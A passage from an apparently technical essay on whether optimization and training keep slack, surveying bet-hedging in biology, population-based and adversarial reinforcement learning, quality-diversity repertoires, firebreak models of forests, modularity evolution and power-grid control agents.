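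The designer of a regret adversary has to decide how large a surge to allow, but doesn't have to estimate how often surges happen. Raising the limit from 200 to 300 raises the order from 190 to 280, even if a surge of 300 almost never happens.

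## Does training with populations favor hedging?

Training with a population can favor hedging if the population consists of opponents that attack the policy in different ways. Copying the most successful learners can discourage hedging, because the policy that scores highest in a short test often took a risk and got lucky. Engineers can also keep a large set of different policies for later use, which provides slack even if none of the policies hedges.

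### Three methods under one name

Engineers usually use the name population-based training for the method of copying successful learners. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used it to tune hyperparameters, which are settings of the training process itself, such as the size of each update to the network. In their reinforcement learning experiments, it worked as follows:

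1. Between 10 and 80 learners train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. From time to time, the program ranks them by their rewards in their last 10 episodes.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random learner in the top 20%.
4. The program changes the copied hyperparameters a little, and training continues.
5. At the end, the program returns the policy with the highest score.

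Population-based training raised the average score on a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks from 93% to 106% of human performance. But the method doesn't vary the environment. All the learners face the same training distribution, so any incentive to keep a reserve has to come from the simulator.

Training against a pool of opponents varies the environment because the policy may face a different opponent in each episode. A policy repertoire is a collection of policies that behave differently, and the system keeps all of them after training.

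### Why the best average can lose in the long run

Biologists have studied when selection favors hedging since 1966, when Dan Cohen asked why some seeds of annual plants don't germinate even in good conditions. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and two types of plant multiply their numbers by different amounts:

| | Specialist | Hedger |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | × 2 | × 1.1 |
| Bad year | × 0.3 | × 0.9 |
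| Average of the two | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Long-run growth per year | −22.5% | −0.5% |
| Size after 10 good and 10 bad years | 0.6% of the start | 90% of the start |

The specialist has the higher average but shrinks much faster, because growth multiplies from year to year. One good year and one bad year leave it with 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of its original population. Its long-run multiplier per year is the geometric mean, the square root of 0.6, or about 0.775.

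The hedger's advantage takes many years to appear. After one year, the specialist is ahead half the time. After 20 years, it is ahead only if at least 13 of them were good, which has a probability of 13%. After 100 years, the probability that it is ahead is below 1 in 500.

The bad years also have to hit all the plants at once. If each plant had good and bad years independently of its neighbors, about half the specialists in a large population would double each year while the other half shrank. The specialists' total would then grow by 15% a year, while the hedgers' total stayed level.

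Reinforcement learning usually averages rewards over many separate episodes, which has the same effect as giving each plant its own weather. Longer episodes don't solve this. If an episode lasts 20 years and the score is the final number of plants, the specialist's expected score is about 16 times its starting size, because a few histories with many good years outweigh all the others. To favor the hedger, the designer would have to score something like the logarithm of growth.

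*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* compares bet-hedging to John Kelly's work on gambling, in which a bettor who reinvests all winnings has to protect long-run growth in the same way.

Cohen's model of seeds, as *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets it out, includes an actual reserve. A seed that germinates produces Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability V. If a share p of years are good and a share g of seeds germinate, the long-run growth rate is

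p ln(gY + (1 − g)V) + (1 − p) ln((1 − g)V).

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g = (pY − V) / (Y − V), as long as pY is greater than V.

With Y = 10, V = 0.9 and equally likely good and bad years, 45% of the seeds should germinate. A plant whose seeds all germinated would multiply by 5 a year on average, compared with 2.7 for the hedger, but it would die out in the first bad year. Even if only 1% of years are bad, about 1% of the seeds should stay dormant. The shop with rare surges in demand held a reserve only if shortages were extremely costly, whereas the plant keeps one because a year without survivors ends all future growth. According to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, field studies have clearly demonstrated this kind of hedging in desert plants.

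*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) separates bet-hedging from what it calls insurance. Insurance raises the average chance of survival, as when a small bird stores more fat because winter temperatures vary more. It resembles the newsvendor's reserve. Bet-hedging lowers the average but makes growth steadier across generations. In the paper's model, errors do more harm in one direction than the other. Insurance moves the best trait away from the dangerous side, and bet-hedging can move it further. Training on average reward can produce the insurance, but it doesn't reward the extra margin.

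### What copying the leaders selects

Suppose a population of learners is half specialists and half hedgers, and the program ranks them by their average multiplier. If every learner goes through the same single season and it is good, every specialist outranks every hedger, so the learners at the bottom copy specialists. If the season is bad, they copy hedgers. If each learner instead has ten episodes with its own weather, 62% of the specialists average at least 1.15, while no hedger can average more than 1.1, so in a large population the top fifth are all specialists.

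Choosing policies by a short test can also eliminate those that hold a reserve, even when the reserve raises the average score. Suppose a shop's supplier fails in one season out of ten, a reserve costs 1 per season, and a failure without one costs 20. Holding the reserve costs 1 per season on average, and going without costs 2. But over ten one-season episodes, each policy without a reserve has a 35% chance of never facing a failure, in which case it outscores every policy that held one. If 5 of 40 policies hold no reserve, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them never faces a failure and finishes first.

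Jaderberg and colleagues consider the spread of lucky learners an advantage, because a learner that stumbles on a good strategy passes it on. But a learner that ranks high over ten episodes may have found a good strategy or just had easy weather, and the ranking can't show which.

*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) tested how the selection rule affects risk-taking in simulated animals. The safe type always received a payoff of 10, while the risky type received 5 or 15 with equal probability. When the number of offspring was proportional to payoff, the safe type took over in 53% to 56% of runs. When only the top 10% could reproduce, the risky type nearly always won.

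They also tried risky payoffs that were usually slightly above 10 and occasionally far below it, with the same average. A shop that saves on storage until its supplier fails has payoffs like these. When the top half reproduced, the risky type took over in almost all runs. Jaderberg and colleagues' rule is milder, since the middle 60% of learners continue unchanged and those with the worst losses disappear.

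*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) provides direct evidence that population-based training can favor immediate gains over the final result, although it doesn't concern reserves. The paper used population-based training to set the learning rate of networks that classify photographs. Lowering the learning rate usually gives an immediate improvement, but lowering it too early hurts the final result. Population-based training lowered it early, and its schedules reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. A new version reached 76.5% by evaluating some networks on how fast they improved instead of on their current score.

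In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues traced the problem to frequent selection, which also fills the population with near-copies. They split 32 learners into four groups that evolve at different intervals, the longest 50 times the shortest, and got better long-term results on simulated robots. They also ranked the learners by testing each on 512 episodes. In the shop example, a test that long would almost always favor the policies with a reserve, but it would still favor the specialist over the hedger because the specialist's true average is higher.

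### Evolved caution in small groups

Selection can favor caution even when every gamble has the same average payoff. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, gave each simulated agent an inherited number χ between 0 and 1. Once in its life, the agent won 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise got nothing, so the average payoff was 1 for every value of χ. Agents had offspring in proportion to their payoff. If selection favored no value over another, χ would average 0.5, but in populations of 100 the average reached 0.69 after 950 generations. In populations of 5,000 or more, selection favored safe gambles little or not at all.

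The biologist John Gillespie had explained this effect in the 1970s. In a population of N, the effective fitness of a strategy with mean payoff μ and variance σ² is roughly

μ − σ²/N.

A gamble with χ = 0.5 has a variance of 1, which reduces fitness by 1% in a population of 100 but by only 0.01% in a population of 10,000. Group size mattered more than total population. When Hintze and colleagues divided about 16,000 agents into groups of 128, caution evolved even with frequent migration between groups.

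Hintze and colleagues point out that this is not bet-hedging, because each agent gambles only once and its outcome is independent of the others'. The effect also gives little reason to expect caution from population-based training. The populations there are small enough to produce it, but it fades when agents gamble many times or when the gamble is a small part of their total reward. Learners usually go through many episodes between rankings, and the program copies them by rank rather than in proportion to their rewards.

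### Training against a pool of opponents

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives an example of why one opponent may not be enough. A robot learns to walk east while an opponent produces wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north and may become unstable when the wind stops. An opponent that picks a new direction at random at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out on average. With several opponents, a strong, steady wind could come from either side, so the robot has to walk carefully.

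In their method, the computer picks one opponent at random for each episode. The opponent adds its own commands to the robot's, with up to a quarter of the robot's strength. The method makes the opponents differ only by starting them with different random weights. But if the robot learns to cancel one kind of push, an opponent can gain by finding another.

They trained ten policies per method on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a four-legged walker called Ant. In the tests, some body parts had high friction and others low, in combinations not used in training. The table shows the average rewards.

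| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Randomized mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One opponent | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three opponents | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five opponents | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

On Hopper, training against three opponents did almost as well as randomization, even though the opponents could only interfere with motor commands, not change the friction. On Ant, extra opponents made little difference. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested policies against opponents from other training runs. Policies trained against one opponent did far worse against these opponents than against their own, but policies trained against three generally did not.

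Randomization did surprisingly badly on Half-Cheetah. The policy did well at low friction but much worse elsewhere, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that training on the average let it favor some conditions at the expense of others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the randomized policy averaged 3,864 across the range of mass and friction it trained on, while the policy trained without variation averaged 5,659. Training that succeeded in maximizing the average would have found a policy at least as good as the one trained without variation. Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame difficulties in training, and randomization did best when they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5.

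Like Pinto and colleagues' tests, these tests measured only reward, so they don't show whether the robots hedged. The policies also had no memory they could use to identify their opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues propose adding it, which might improve the scores but would also reduce the need to walk carefully in every episode. They have no firm theory of why training against several opponents helps. On Hopper, the benefit peaked at about three opponents, possibly because each opponent in a larger pool gets less training.

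*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) supports the claim that a policy can overfit to one source of attacks. In simulation, driving policies often did well against the attacks they trained on but worse against unfamiliar ones. The paper's method, which keeps searching for rare dangerous situations, did best across the tests.

*Digital Red Queen* (2026) used language models to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program evolved against a growing set of earlier ones. This favored robust, general strategies, but it also pushed separate runs toward similar behavior. Training against varied opponents may therefore produce winning policies that are much alike.

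### Is a varied population itself slack?

Variety among policies counts as slack only if the alternatives are still available when a shock comes. Population-based training normally discards them, since it returns a single policy. Much of the variety disappears earlier, during training. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two experiments, all the final learners descended from one initial learner.

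A search that builds a repertoire keeps alternative solutions. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes how the six-legged robot mentioned earlier got its spare gaits. Before deployment, a program simulated millions of gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. It kept the fastest gait of each kind, about 13,000 in all. When the real robot slows down, it tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, and updates its predictions for similar gaits. It repeats this until a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any other.

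When one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or two legs were missing, a standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 meters per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. The robot typically found a replacement gait in about a minute, after eight trials, and then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second. When it searched without its repertoire of gaits, it didn't find one that worked. This comparison removed the slack but kept the ability to adapt, so it shows that recovery depended on the gaits the robot already had.

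Building the repertoire took computing time before deployment but didn't make the robot walk more slowly. The undamaged robot found a gait of 0.32 meters per second, faster than the standard one. But as with Liu and colleagues' robots, which learned from their falls, trial and error works only if the first failure isn't too severe.

Some of the spare policies may also be worse than they look. Programs that build repertoires usually keep the highest-scoring policy of each kind, so when scores are noisy they tend to keep lucky ones (*Extract-QD Framework*, 2025). *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes a related bias toward policies whose behavior varies a lot between runs, because such a policy can fill several places in the repertoire. Repeated tests reduce both problems, but the best-scoring policy may not be the most consistent one, so the designer may have to choose between them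 (*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, 2024).

Variety can also help when many policies run at once. If a company uses the same policy in every shop, a shock that the policy can't handle hits all of them together. Suppose instead that some shops grow like the specialist and others like the hedger, and the company rebalances at the start of each year to keep a seventh of its money in specialists and the rest in hedgers. Its capital then multiplies by about 1.23 in a good year and 0.81 in a bad one, so it just holds steady in the long run. With only specialists it would lose 22.5% a year, and with only hedgers 0.5%.

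Biologists call this diversifying bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual does moderately well in all conditions. A single type of plant can diversify by producing both dormant and germinating seeds, and an ordering policy can diversify by splitting orders between two suppliers. A robot can use only one gait at a time, so it has to store the spare ones.

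## Does variability lead to loosely coupled designs?

Varied conditions can lead an optimizer to keep the parts of a system separate, but it separates them most where shocks were common in training. The clearest example is a mathematical model of a forest. In simulated evolution, changing goals can also split a network into nearly independent parts if the goals share components, though penalizing connections has the same effect even when the goals stay fixed. Most of this research predates 2020 and used simple models rather than learned policies.

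### Firebreaks in an optimized forest

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, late 1990s) models a forest as a grid of squares that each hold a tree or are empty. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, it burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring squares. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees after the fire. Empty squares that stop a fire from spreading are slack, because planting them would raise the yield if there were no sparks.

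A forest planted at random has its highest yield when trees cover about 59% of the grid. Beyond that, most trees join into one connected mass that a single spark can burn. Carlson and Doyle instead started with an empty 32 by 32 grid and repeatedly added a tree wherever it would most increase the expected yield, given the chance of a spark landing on each square. This produced compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, and the yield rose above 0.9.

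Firebreaks are worthwhile because the location of the next spark is uncertain. An optimizer given the exact location could leave that square empty and plant all the others. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best layout would be a regular grid of equal patches. In Carlson and Doyle's main example, sparks were common in one corner and rare elsewhere, and most of the firebreaks were in that corner.

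Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best patch size for a continuous version of the model. The forest has a total area of 1, and a single spark lands on it. The symbols are:

- p, the probability per unit of area that the spark lands at a given spot
- s, the area of the patch around that spot
- d, the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a forest
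- a, the timber lost per unit length of firebreak
- g, a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches

A spark burns the whole patch it lands in, so the expected fire loss per unit of area is ps. The firebreak around a patch costs agd·s^((d−1)/d), and dividing by the patch's area gives agd·s^(−1/d) per unit of area. The best patch size minimizes the sum of the two:

ps + agd·s^(−1/d).

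Larger patches lose more to fire but need less firebreak. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p = ag·s^(−(d+1)/d), and therefore

s = (ag/p)^(d/(d+1)).

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so a place 1,000 times less likely to be hit gets a patch 100 times larger. Patch size scales with the cost of firebreaks by the same exponent, so doubling that cost makes every patch 59% larger.

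In two dimensions, the formula also implies that fires at least 100 times as large are about 1,000 times as rare, but Newman and colleagues note that in real forests they are only about 10 times as rare. Manning, Carlson and Doyle get much closer to the data on wildfires and power outages in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, using a version in which firebreaks are scarce. When an optimizer has little slack to distribute, large failures make up a bigger share of all failures.

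### When the sparks move

Carlson and Doyle call the result highly optimized tolerance. Such a system is robust to the shocks it was designed for but very sensitive to other shocks and to flaws in its construction.

Suppose a spark is 1,000 times as likely to land in the busy half of a forest as in the quiet half, and firebreaks cost enough that the best patch size in the busy half is 0.1% of the forest. The best patch size in the quiet half is then 10%. The forest has 500 small patches and 5 large ones, and the average fire burns 0.11% of it. If the sparks move to the quiet half, the average fire burns 10%, about 90 times as much.

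Carlson and Doyle describe a similar effect for a forest optimized for sparks that cluster in one area. If sparks then fall evenly, the probability of a fire increases with its size, because sparks are more likely to hit a large patch. A gap in a firebreak between a small patch and a large one in the two-part forest can also let an ordinary spark in the small patch burn 10% of the forest instead of 0.1%. A randomly planted forest has no such weak points, though its yield is far lower. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers often protect against surprises by staying below the peak yield, which in the forest means planting fewer trees.

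Newman and colleagues tried giving large fires extra weight. Their risk-averse optimizer maximizes the expected value of

(1 − s)^α / α,

where α = 1 gives the ordinary objective and lower values penalize large losses more heavily. At α = −5, one more tree lost in a fire that burns half the forest counts 64 times as much as one lost in a tiny fire.

On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 with the ordinary objective to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5, but the largest fires almost disappeared. Hedging against large fires therefore reduced the average yield only slightly, though Newman and colleagues warn that the reduction could be larger in other models.

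They also conjectured that the risk-averse forest would cope better with moved sparks and broken firebreaks because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. Their formulas allow a rough check on the two-part forest. With the same total amount of firebreak and α = −5, the large patches shrink from 10% of the forest to about 7.6%, and the small ones grow very slightly. The table shows how much of the forest the average fire burns, and includes a regular grid with the same amount of firebreak.

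| Layout | Sparks mostly in the busy half | Sparks spread evenly | Sparks mostly in the quiet half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for average yield | 0.11% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Risk-averse, α = −5 | 0.11% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Regular grid | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

In this example the conjecture is right, but the improvement is small. The risk-averse objective mainly penalizes fires that burn a large part of the forest, and 10% is not large enough to change the layout much. The regular grid triples the ordinary fire loss but prevents nearly all the damage when the sparks move. A designer would have to spread the sparks evenly in training to get this grid from an optimizer, even though real sparks don't fall that way.

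The length of each design's test matters too. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, evolved a population of 1,000 small forests by mutation and selection. They scored one type, the "tortoises", on average yield over every possible spark, and the other, the "hares", on a single random spark per generation. Forests with a yield below 0.4 died.

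Both types evolved firebreaks where sparks were common. The hares lost theirs where sparks were rare, so they grew more trees and usually scored higher than the tortoises. Eventually a spark landed in the unprotected area and killed nearly all the hares. Zhou and colleagues had reserved 50 places for each type, so the hares recovered and crowded out the tortoises again until the next rare spark. Without reserved places, one type took over early by chance, and if it was the hares, they eventually died out.

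The two types faced exactly the same sparks, so rare shocks in the environment were not enough to preserve the firebreaks. Those shocks also had to affect selection in every generation. Short tests cause the same problem in population-based training. In another variant with evenly spread sparks, forests evolved a roughly regular grid of firebreaks.

*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies the same idea to aging. In its model of the immune system, cells tuned to past infections gradually replace general-purpose ones, which improves protection against common infections and weakens it against rare ones.

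### Networks that evolve toward changing goals

Biologists study a different kind of separation, called modularity. A network is modular if it consists of clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. A change in one cluster then has little effect on the others, so modularity is a form of loose coupling.

Simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs rather than loosely coupled ones. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score higher. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because there are many ways to gain a little fitness by connecting them.

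In 2005, Kashtan and Alon found a way to prevent this. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs. One goal was to report whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. With this goal fixed, evolution typically produced a compact, tangled circuit, such as one with 10 gates. They then switched the goal every 20 generations between this "and" version and an "or" version, which required only one of the two conditions. A typical circuit now had 11 gates, one more than the compact example, in three modules, one for each pair of inputs and one to combine their answers. When the goal switched, only a few connections had to change.

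The 2009 model explains why this happens. It has two inputs and two outputs, and each output can depend on both inputs. The first output's connections to the two inputs have strengths a₁ and a₂. Fitness falls as the output error grows and, much more weakly, as the sum of the squared strengths grows.

Suppose both inputs are always 1 and the first output should also be 1. Any strengths with a₁ + a₂ = 1 give the right answer. Using only the first input gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using both equally gives (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, so the best network is tangled. Now suppose the goal sometimes changes to one where the inputs are 1 and −1 and the first output should still be 1. This requires a₁ − a₂ = 1. The only strengths that satisfy both goals are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, so the first output depends only on the first input. By the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input.

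A chain with shops in two towns could have the same problem. If sales in the two towns always rise and fall together, a program can set each town's orders from the two towns' average sales, and training doesn't penalize this connection. If sales sometimes move in opposite directions, the program has to learn to base each town's orders on that town's sales. The variation helps because it makes the connection harmful during training, but it doesn't create spare stock.

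If the goal changes too rarely, the network has time to drift to the tangled design that is best for the current goal. Modularity also decays if the goal stops changing. Fast changes are fine when one network can satisfy every goal, as in the two-input example. Evolution then favors the network with the best average fitness, and domain randomization also scores a policy by its average. But if each goal needs slightly different modules, the network needs enough time between changes to adjust. Within these limits, a wide range of speeds worked.

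Changing goals at random usually doesn't produce modules. Two random goals rarely have a solution in common, so the network moves back and forth between them and does neither well. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion". Occasionally a single non-modular network satisfies both goals, and evolution finds it quickly.

### Ready for related goals only

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules that had evolved under changing goals were also better prepared for new ones. The goal for the RNA was to fold into a given shape. Facilitated variation means that small genetic changes often produce large, useful changes in what an organism does.

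Populations that had evolved under changing goals could often switch back to a familiar goal within one generation, with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to reach the same goal.

Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers from both populations and let them compete on goals that neither had encountered. When the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, the population with the varied history won in about 75% of runs for circuits and 68% for RNA. When one part was new, it won in about 70% of runs for circuits but had no clear advantage for RNA. When the goal was random, the two populations were equally likely to win. The varied history therefore helped only with new goals that shared the structure of earlier ones.

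They also measured coupling directly by mutating one module and recording how much the others changed. In circuits evolved under a fixed goal, the other modules typically changed by 4%, compared with 1% in circuits evolved under changing goals. In RNA, the difference was too small to be clear.

The more loosely coupled networks were less resistant to damage than networks from fixed-goal populations, which were better at keeping their function after a random mutation. Changing goals favored networks in which a single mutation could switch a module to another function, and this also made them easier to disrupt. The networks recovered from a change of goal by mutating further, which resembles retraining a policy after a shock, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a finished policy would survive a shock without retraining.

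The advantage disappeared quickly once the goal stopped changing. Even slight selection for smaller circuits made it fall within a few tens of generations. A policy trained under varied conditions and then fine-tuned on normal operation might lose loose coupling in a similar way, although Parter and colleagues did not study learned policies.

### Is change necessary?

Modularity has explanations other than changing goals. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) divides the explanations into two groups. In one, selection favors modules because they bring an advantage, such as stability or faster adaptation. In the other, modules arise as a side effect of something else.

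Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that selecting for shorter connections had a strong side effect on modularity. They evolved networks to detect whether certain shapes appeared on both the left and the right of an eight-pixel pattern. The goal never changed. One group of networks evolved for accuracy alone, while the other also faced some selection for shorter connections. After 25,000 generations, the researchers measured modularity with Q, a standard score that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance.

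| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Typical accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Networks with separate left and right modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Connection costs alone produced about as much modularity as goals that changed at the most effective speed, and more than goals that changed slowly. Combining connection costs with changing goals produced the most. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that connection costs also led to hierarchies, in which modules contain smaller modules. Hierarchy sped up adaptation even after they controlled for modularity.

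Pressure for efficiency loosens coupling when it penalizes links between parts and tightens coupling when it penalizes buffers. Costs reduce slack in both the forest and the shop. In the forest, for example, firebreaks are expensive, so saving money means building fewer of them, which exposes more trees to each spark. In Clune and colleagues' networks, connections are penalized, so reducing the penalty means having fewer links between parts.

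The form of the penalty on connections may matter too. Kashtan and colleagues' model also penalized connections, yet its best network for a fixed goal was tangled. Its penalty was based on squared strength, so splitting one strong connection into two weak ones reduced it. Clune and colleagues penalized each connection however weak, which favors having fewer of them. This may not be the whole explanation, since Kashtan and colleagues report similar results with some other penalties based on strength.

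In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) showed that modules can also arise when one network has to do several jobs. They simulated networks of genes that switch each other on and off. Each of 200 populations first evolved to produce one pattern of active genes. Selection then favored networks that could produce both that pattern and a second one, as when the same genes help to build different parts of a body. The two patterns differed in half of the genes.

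Modularity increased in most populations. Genes that had to stay the same tended to form one module, and genes that had to change tended to form another, because connections between the two groups made it harder to keep one the same while changing the other. Adding a third pattern increased modularity further, but modularity did not increase when every gene had to differ between the two patterns. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) later found larger increases in networks with fewer connections.

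In these simulations, modularity depended on jobs that partly overlapped, as Kashtan and Alon's goals did. It didn't depend on goals that changed over time, because both jobs mattered in every generation. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also point out that although natural environments change often, nobody knows how often the changes recombine the same subgoals. The same question applies to training simulators, because randomizing friction and weight gives a robot many versions of one task, and that task may not separate into parts.

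A changing opponent doesn't guarantee modularity either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated gene networks under alternating pressure from hosts and parasites. Modularity did not increase under any setting, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. This is a reason to doubt that adversarial training alone would produce loosely coupled networks.

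### Bacteria in stable and changing habitats

Data from bacteria seemed to confirm that variable environments favor modules. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) compared the networks of chemical reactions that keep 117 species alive. They ranked habitats from the most constant, inside the cells or body of a host, to the most variable, the soil. Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63. These species also tended to have larger networks, and after Parter and colleagues removed the effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.24.

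A comparison of two related bacteria suggests how a stable habitat might remove the separation between pathways. *E. coli*, which moves between animals and the outside world, has separate pathways for making the amino acid histidine and for making purines, which are building blocks of DNA. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, constantly makes histidine for its host, so its purine pathway can rely on a by-product of making histidine, and the two pathways have partly merged. The merged design needs fewer enzymes, but *Buchnera* can no longer stop making histidine without affecting its purine production. Metabolic networks from constant habitats also tended to have fewer alternative routes between chemicals, so they may have lost spare capacity as well as separation.

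The causation behind the correlation could also run the other way. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (2012) suggests that species with modular networks may adapt more easily and therefore spread to more habitats. It also notes that a study of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, found no link between modularity and variable habitats.

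A larger problem is that the pattern disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the bacteria with a newer database of reactions. The same method gave a correlation of 0.31 with an older version of the database and −0.03 with the newer one. The typical network had grown by about half between the two versions, and the networks of species from the most constant habitats had grown the most. Takemoto concluded that the original pattern probably came from missing reactions.

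This removes the main evidence that variable habitats generally make bacteria more modular. Takemoto allows that a better measure of variability might show an effect. The *Buchnera* example still shows that pathways can merge in a species whose needs are constant, but one pair of species can't establish a general rule.

### Inside the policy and outside it

Kashtan and colleagues' model is the closest link between this research and trained neural networks. Its connection strengths follow the slope of the fitness function, much as a neural network's weights follow the slope of the training objective. Its penalty on squared connection strengths matches weight decay, a common training penalty. The model therefore describes a very simple neural network with one layer. It shows that gradual training on varied examples can separate the connections in such a network, but not that the same happens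 in networks with many layers.

Earlier results on networks that learn were mixed. Clune and colleagues describe a study in which penalizing the length of connections made a neural network more modular, but a later attempt with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

Even a perfectly modular policy could run a tightly coupled system. Suppose a policy controls a packing line in which station A passes boxes to station B, which passes them to station C. The policy's network could have a separate module for each station, but if every box waiting between stations lowers the reward, the policy may learn to keep none waiting. B and C would then stop soon after A does. A network without separate modules could learn to keep an hour's worth of boxes between A and B, so that B and C could run for an hour after A stops.

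A tester therefore has to stop a station to measure coupling on the packing line. Disabling part of the policy's network would reveal only the coupling inside the network.

The forest is a better guide to the packing line than the logic circuits are, because its optimizer arranges the system itself. If only A ever breaks down in training, and boxes are cheaper to store before B has worked on them, we would expect the policy to keep its spare boxes just after A. If B breaks down instead, those boxes can't reach C, which stops almost at once. To protect C, the designer would have to make B break down in training too, often enough that keeping boxes after B is worth the extra storage cost.

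## What do agents trained for power grids and supply chains do?

Agents that train against line failures keep a simulated power grid running longer when lines fail. But of the agents tested for advance preparation, only one clearly kept the grid better prepared before a failure. Learned ordering policies can hold about as much spare stock as theory recommends for the variation in their simulators. At Amazon and Alibaba, policies trained in simulators that assumed reliable deliveries held less stock than the systems they replaced, with no measurable loss of sales or rise in shortages.

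### A grid that can lose any line

In Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions built around a shared simulator, a software agent operates a power grid in five-minute steps. It can change the generators' output or rearrange the connections inside substations. Each substation has two busbars, the metal conductors that lines attach to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes that power can take and usually costs less than changing generator output.

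A power line's loading is the current it carries as a share of its thermal limit, the most current it can carry without overheating. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a line may disconnect if it stays overloaded. Its power then flows through other lines, which can overload in turn until the grid blacks out.

Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes it as a requirement that the grid keep working normally after losing any single line or power plant. Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a town, and each can carry 100 units. If one failed, the other would have to carry everything, so the rule limits their combined load to 100 units. Each line then runs half empty, with the unused capacity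 held in reserve. With three such lines, the limit would be 200 units and each would run a third empty.

The competition's reward has no term for spare capacity. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* that the agent earns a constant minus its operating cost at each step, and nothing after a blackout. The operating cost covers energy lost as heat in the lines and changes to generator output. Heat losses grow with the square of the current, so sending 50 units down each of two identical lines wastes half as much energy as sending 100 down one. The reward therefore gives the agent some reason to spread power out, which can leave spare capacity as a side effect.

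An overloaded line doesn't always disconnect at once, so the agent also has some time to respond. It can keep the grid in a state that would survive any cut, or it can wait for a cut and then reroute the power. Both approaches would score the same on a survival test.

### Which agents were prepared before the cut?

Omnes, Marot and Donnot, who worked at the French grid operator RTE, designed the opponent for one of the 2020 competitions. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, favoring lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. Omnes and colleagues then compared three agents from that competition, one from a competition without attacks, and a simple agent that only reconnects lines.

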